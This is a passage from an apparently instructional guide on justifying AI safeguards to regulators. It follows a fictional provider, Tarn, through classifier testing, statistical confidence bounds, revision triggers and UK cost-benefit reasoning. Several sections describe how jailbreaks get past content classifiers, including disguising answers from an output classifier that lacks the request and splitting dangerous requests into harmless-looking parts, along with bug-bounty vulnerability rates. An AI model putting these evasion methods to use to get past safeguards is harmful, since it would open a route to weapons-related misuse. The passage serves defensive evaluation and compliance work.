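- who attacked the system, and how many attempts they made
- what counted as a success
- how many harmless requests the safeguards refused
- the date of the test and the version of the model.

Where a card omits one of these, Tarn should write "not reported". Companies sometimes withhold details for security reasons, as Sharma and colleagues did, so an omission is poor evidence that a competitor lacks a measure.

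If most leading providers use classifiers that evaluate a request and its answer together, Tarn's two separate classifiers probably fall short of best practice, even though the Report lists filters.

### Step 5: look for newer research

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic published a follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026, too late for the February edition to cover. It describes the company's earlier design, with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, as "last-generation". Attackers had found ways to disguise answers so that they looked harmless to a classifier that did not have access to the request. The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer in the context of the conversation. They then reduced the computation required by having a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a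 larger one.

Participants in a bug bounty programme attacked each design. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack drew answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1 in 53,000 |
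| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 in 113,000 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 1 in 114,000 |

The newer designs look about twice as good, but the counts are small. If the first two designs were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still happen about one time in four. Adding the third row reduces that to about one in thirteen, though the researchers had changed the questions and the rewards by then. The direction of the result is plausible, especially as it has a clear reason, but Tarn should not quote "twice as good" as a measurement.

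The final version in the paper also uses signals from inside the guarded model. It flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, and over 1,700 hours of attacks produced no method that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. The follow-up compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the earlier system, but the 0.38% was the increase in refusals, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

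Bug bounties can miss universal jailbreaks. According to a footnote, no bounty participant found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

Tarn's classifiers use the older design, which its developers have replaced. It would be very hard to argue that this design is still at the forefront of the field, so the draft sentence has to be removed whatever Tarn's tests show.

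### Step 6: test the safeguard on the provider's own model

Tarn's first test is very weak evidence that its filter is any better than an older design that Anthropic has abandoned. Outside testers made 9,000 attempts to get answers about biological weapons, and none found a high-risk vulnerability as Anthropic's researchers define it. But the older design had one such vulnerability per 53,000 queries, and 9,000 attempts against a filter that weak would also find nothing about 85% of the time.

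If *n* independent attempts all fail, we can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*. Tarn therefore needs about 160,000 failed attempts in a row to show a rate below 1 in 53,000, and about 340,000 to show a rate below 1 in 113,000. Few providers could pay people to make that many, so most of the attempts would have to be automated. These comparisons are rough because Anthropic's figures depend on its own attackers and questions.

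Tarn runs 160,000 attempts, most of them automated, and finds four methods that work. All four work because the output classifier has no access to the request. Tarn replaces its two classifiers with an exchange classifier, repeats the test with new attacks, and finds none that work. It also checks that the new classifier blocks few harmless questions from biology students.

Under the Code, testers must match the skill of the attackers in the provider's own risk scenarios. Tarn's scenarios include a small group with programming experience, so a test by volunteers typing into a chat window would not have been enough.

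Tarn should also have experts grade the leaked answers, because an attack can make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attack methods on a set of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Tarn should not count this loss of accuracy as a safeguard, though, because the large difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

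### Step 7: write the justification

The weak version of the key sentence is the one in Tarn's draft:

> Our safeguards are state of the art, as the International AI Safety Report confirms.

A sound version would be:

> Tarn considers its exchange classifier appropriate for the risk of biological misuse because 160,000 attempts on the deployed model in November 2026 (test 14) revealed no high-risk vulnerability. Tarn cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 (DSIT 2026/001, section 3.3, "Content filters") only to show that filters are a recognised type of safeguard and that some attacks defeat them.

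A reviewer can check every part of this. It names a hazard, a model, a test and a date, and it limits what the citation has to prove. The sentences around it should state the uncertainty and explain the choice of design:

> This result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 53,000 attempts. Tarn replaced its separate input and output classifiers after its own tests and research published in January 2026 found weaknesses in that design. On 1 December 2026, Tarn compared its safeguards and test methods with those described in other providers' system cards (see annex C).

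Tarn should keep this text with the justifications it has to show the AI Office on request under Measure 10.1. The text does not include a claim that the classifier is state of the art, because the Code does not require that claim if the classifier is appropriate. The claim about the testing needs its own paragraph comparing test 14 with the best methods in annex C. If a competitor's automated attacks are clearly stronger than Tarn's, that claim will fail even though the classifier passed.

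### Step 8: set triggers for revision

Measure 7.2 also requires a Signatory to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, that is a ground for updating the Model Report under Measure 7.6. So a trigger creates work for the provider, which may tempt it to write vague ones. "Significant developments in the field" is a poor trigger because nobody can tell when it has happened. Tarn's list is more specific:

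- Anyone finds a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.
- Tarn gives the model a new tool, such as web search, or lets it use much more computing power per answer.
- Another provider reports a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model or filter.
- Someone publishes an attack that defeats exchange classifiers.
- A new edition or Key Update changes the "Content filters" entry.

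The last trigger is Tarn's own addition, and it should lead only to a check of the file. When Tarn itself makes the change, as with web search, it has to finish the new assessment before customers get the feature. Each trigger also needs a named person to watch for it, or the list will probably go unread until the next scheduled update.

### The British version

In Britain, the author of a safety case has to compare the cost of a measure with the risk it removes. Suppose Tarn has a duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and is considering an additional filter that would cost £4 million a year. Tarn estimates that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that uses its model and causes £10 billion of harm, and that the filter would halve that chance.

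The expected harm without the filter is 0.001 × £10 billion, or £10 million a year. Halving the chance saves £5 million a year, which is more than the filter costs, so Tarn has to install it. If the filter cost £6 million, it would cost a fifth more than it saves, but Tarn would probably still have to install it because the cost would not be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The Report provides none of the four inputs.

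| Input | Where Tarn could find it | What the February edition offers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of £4 million a year | Its own engineering and computing budget | The remark that filters need extra computing power, with no amount |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance each year | A threat model covering who might attempt an attack, whether they would use Tarn's model, and what else they would need | No probability |
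| £10 billion of harm | Public health modelling, for example 5,000 deaths at an assumed £2 million each | No estimate in money |
| The filter halves the chance | Tests on Tarn's model, combined with the threat model | "Very effective", with no figure, and a warning about some attacks |

The last input is the easiest to get wrong, because a test of single attempts can overstate how much the filter reduces the risk. Suppose a test shows that the filter reduces the success rate of a single attempt from 10% to 5%. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 99.5% of the time without the filter and 92.3% of the time with it. The filter then reduces the chance of a successful attack by about 7%, rather than half, which saves £0.7 million a year. It costs more than five times that, so Tarn could at least argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

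The same test result can make the filter clearly compulsory or leave that open to debate, depending on how persistent the attackers are. The filter is worth much more if Tarn closes accounts after a few suspicious attempts, which is a reason to assess the two measures together.

The Report supports two modest points in this safety case. It shows that filters exist, so Tarn cannot leave them off its list of options. It also shows that some attacks defeat them, so Tarn has to explain how its estimate of the benefit allows for those attacks.

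### Common errors

A reviewer can quickly find most bad citations by crossing out every reference to the Report and checking what evidence is left. Tarn's draft sentence would have none, while the sound version would still have its test.

| Error | Typical wording | How a reviewer spots it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a listing as an endorsement | "The Report recommends content filters" | Look for "recommends", "requires" or "confirms" near the citation, since the edition recommends nothing |
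| Using absence as an excuse | "The Report does not mention exchange classifiers, so we did not consider them" | Search later papers and other providers' system cards for the measure |
| Using a general finding as evidence about one's own model | "Filters are very effective, so our model is safe" | Ask for the test, its date and the version of the model |
| Presenting an old rate as a current one | "Attackers succeed about half the time within ten attempts" | Check whether the sentence names the models and their dates |
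| Quoting only the praise | "The Report calls filters very effective" | Read the next sentence of the entry |
| Borrowing a result about another hazard | "Classifiers block 95% of attacks", in an argument about biological weapons | Open the study and see what the attackers asked for |

Some of these errors can work against a provider. A provider that presents the "half the time" figure as current may make its own safeguards look weaker than they are. A reviewer should still object, because the file contains no evidence of how the provider's model performs.

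### When a developer claims ignorance

Suppose that in autumn 2026 someone gets past another provider's filter by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, and the provider tells the regulator that it could not have foreseen this. The February edition is good evidence against that claim. It has been free online since 3 February 2026, and it describes this method at the start of section 3.3. It cites a 2024 conference paper as an example, so the weakness was public even earlier.

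The regulator also needs to show that the provider should have looked. For a Signatory, the regulator can rely on the duties in the AI Office's Code to gather information about each risk and to consider known ways to get around a mitigation. The provider's own file may also help. If the file cites section 3.3 to support the use of filters, the provider can hardly claim that it never saw the warning at the start of that section.

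The regulator can then ask whether the provider tested for split requests, what it found, and who decided that the result was acceptable. A provider that had tested for them and accepted a small remaining risk would have an answer, even if the regulator disagreed with it, but one that had never tested would have little to say.

This shows what the provider could have known but does not establish a breach. The regulator still has to show that the law required something more, such as a monitor that reads whole conversations, and that the provider could have put it in place.

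The warning also has to be specific. The "Content filters" entry mentions only "some attacks", which a regulator could quote after almost any breach, including one that used a completely new method. The passage on smaller steps is much stronger evidence because it describes a method the provider could have tested.
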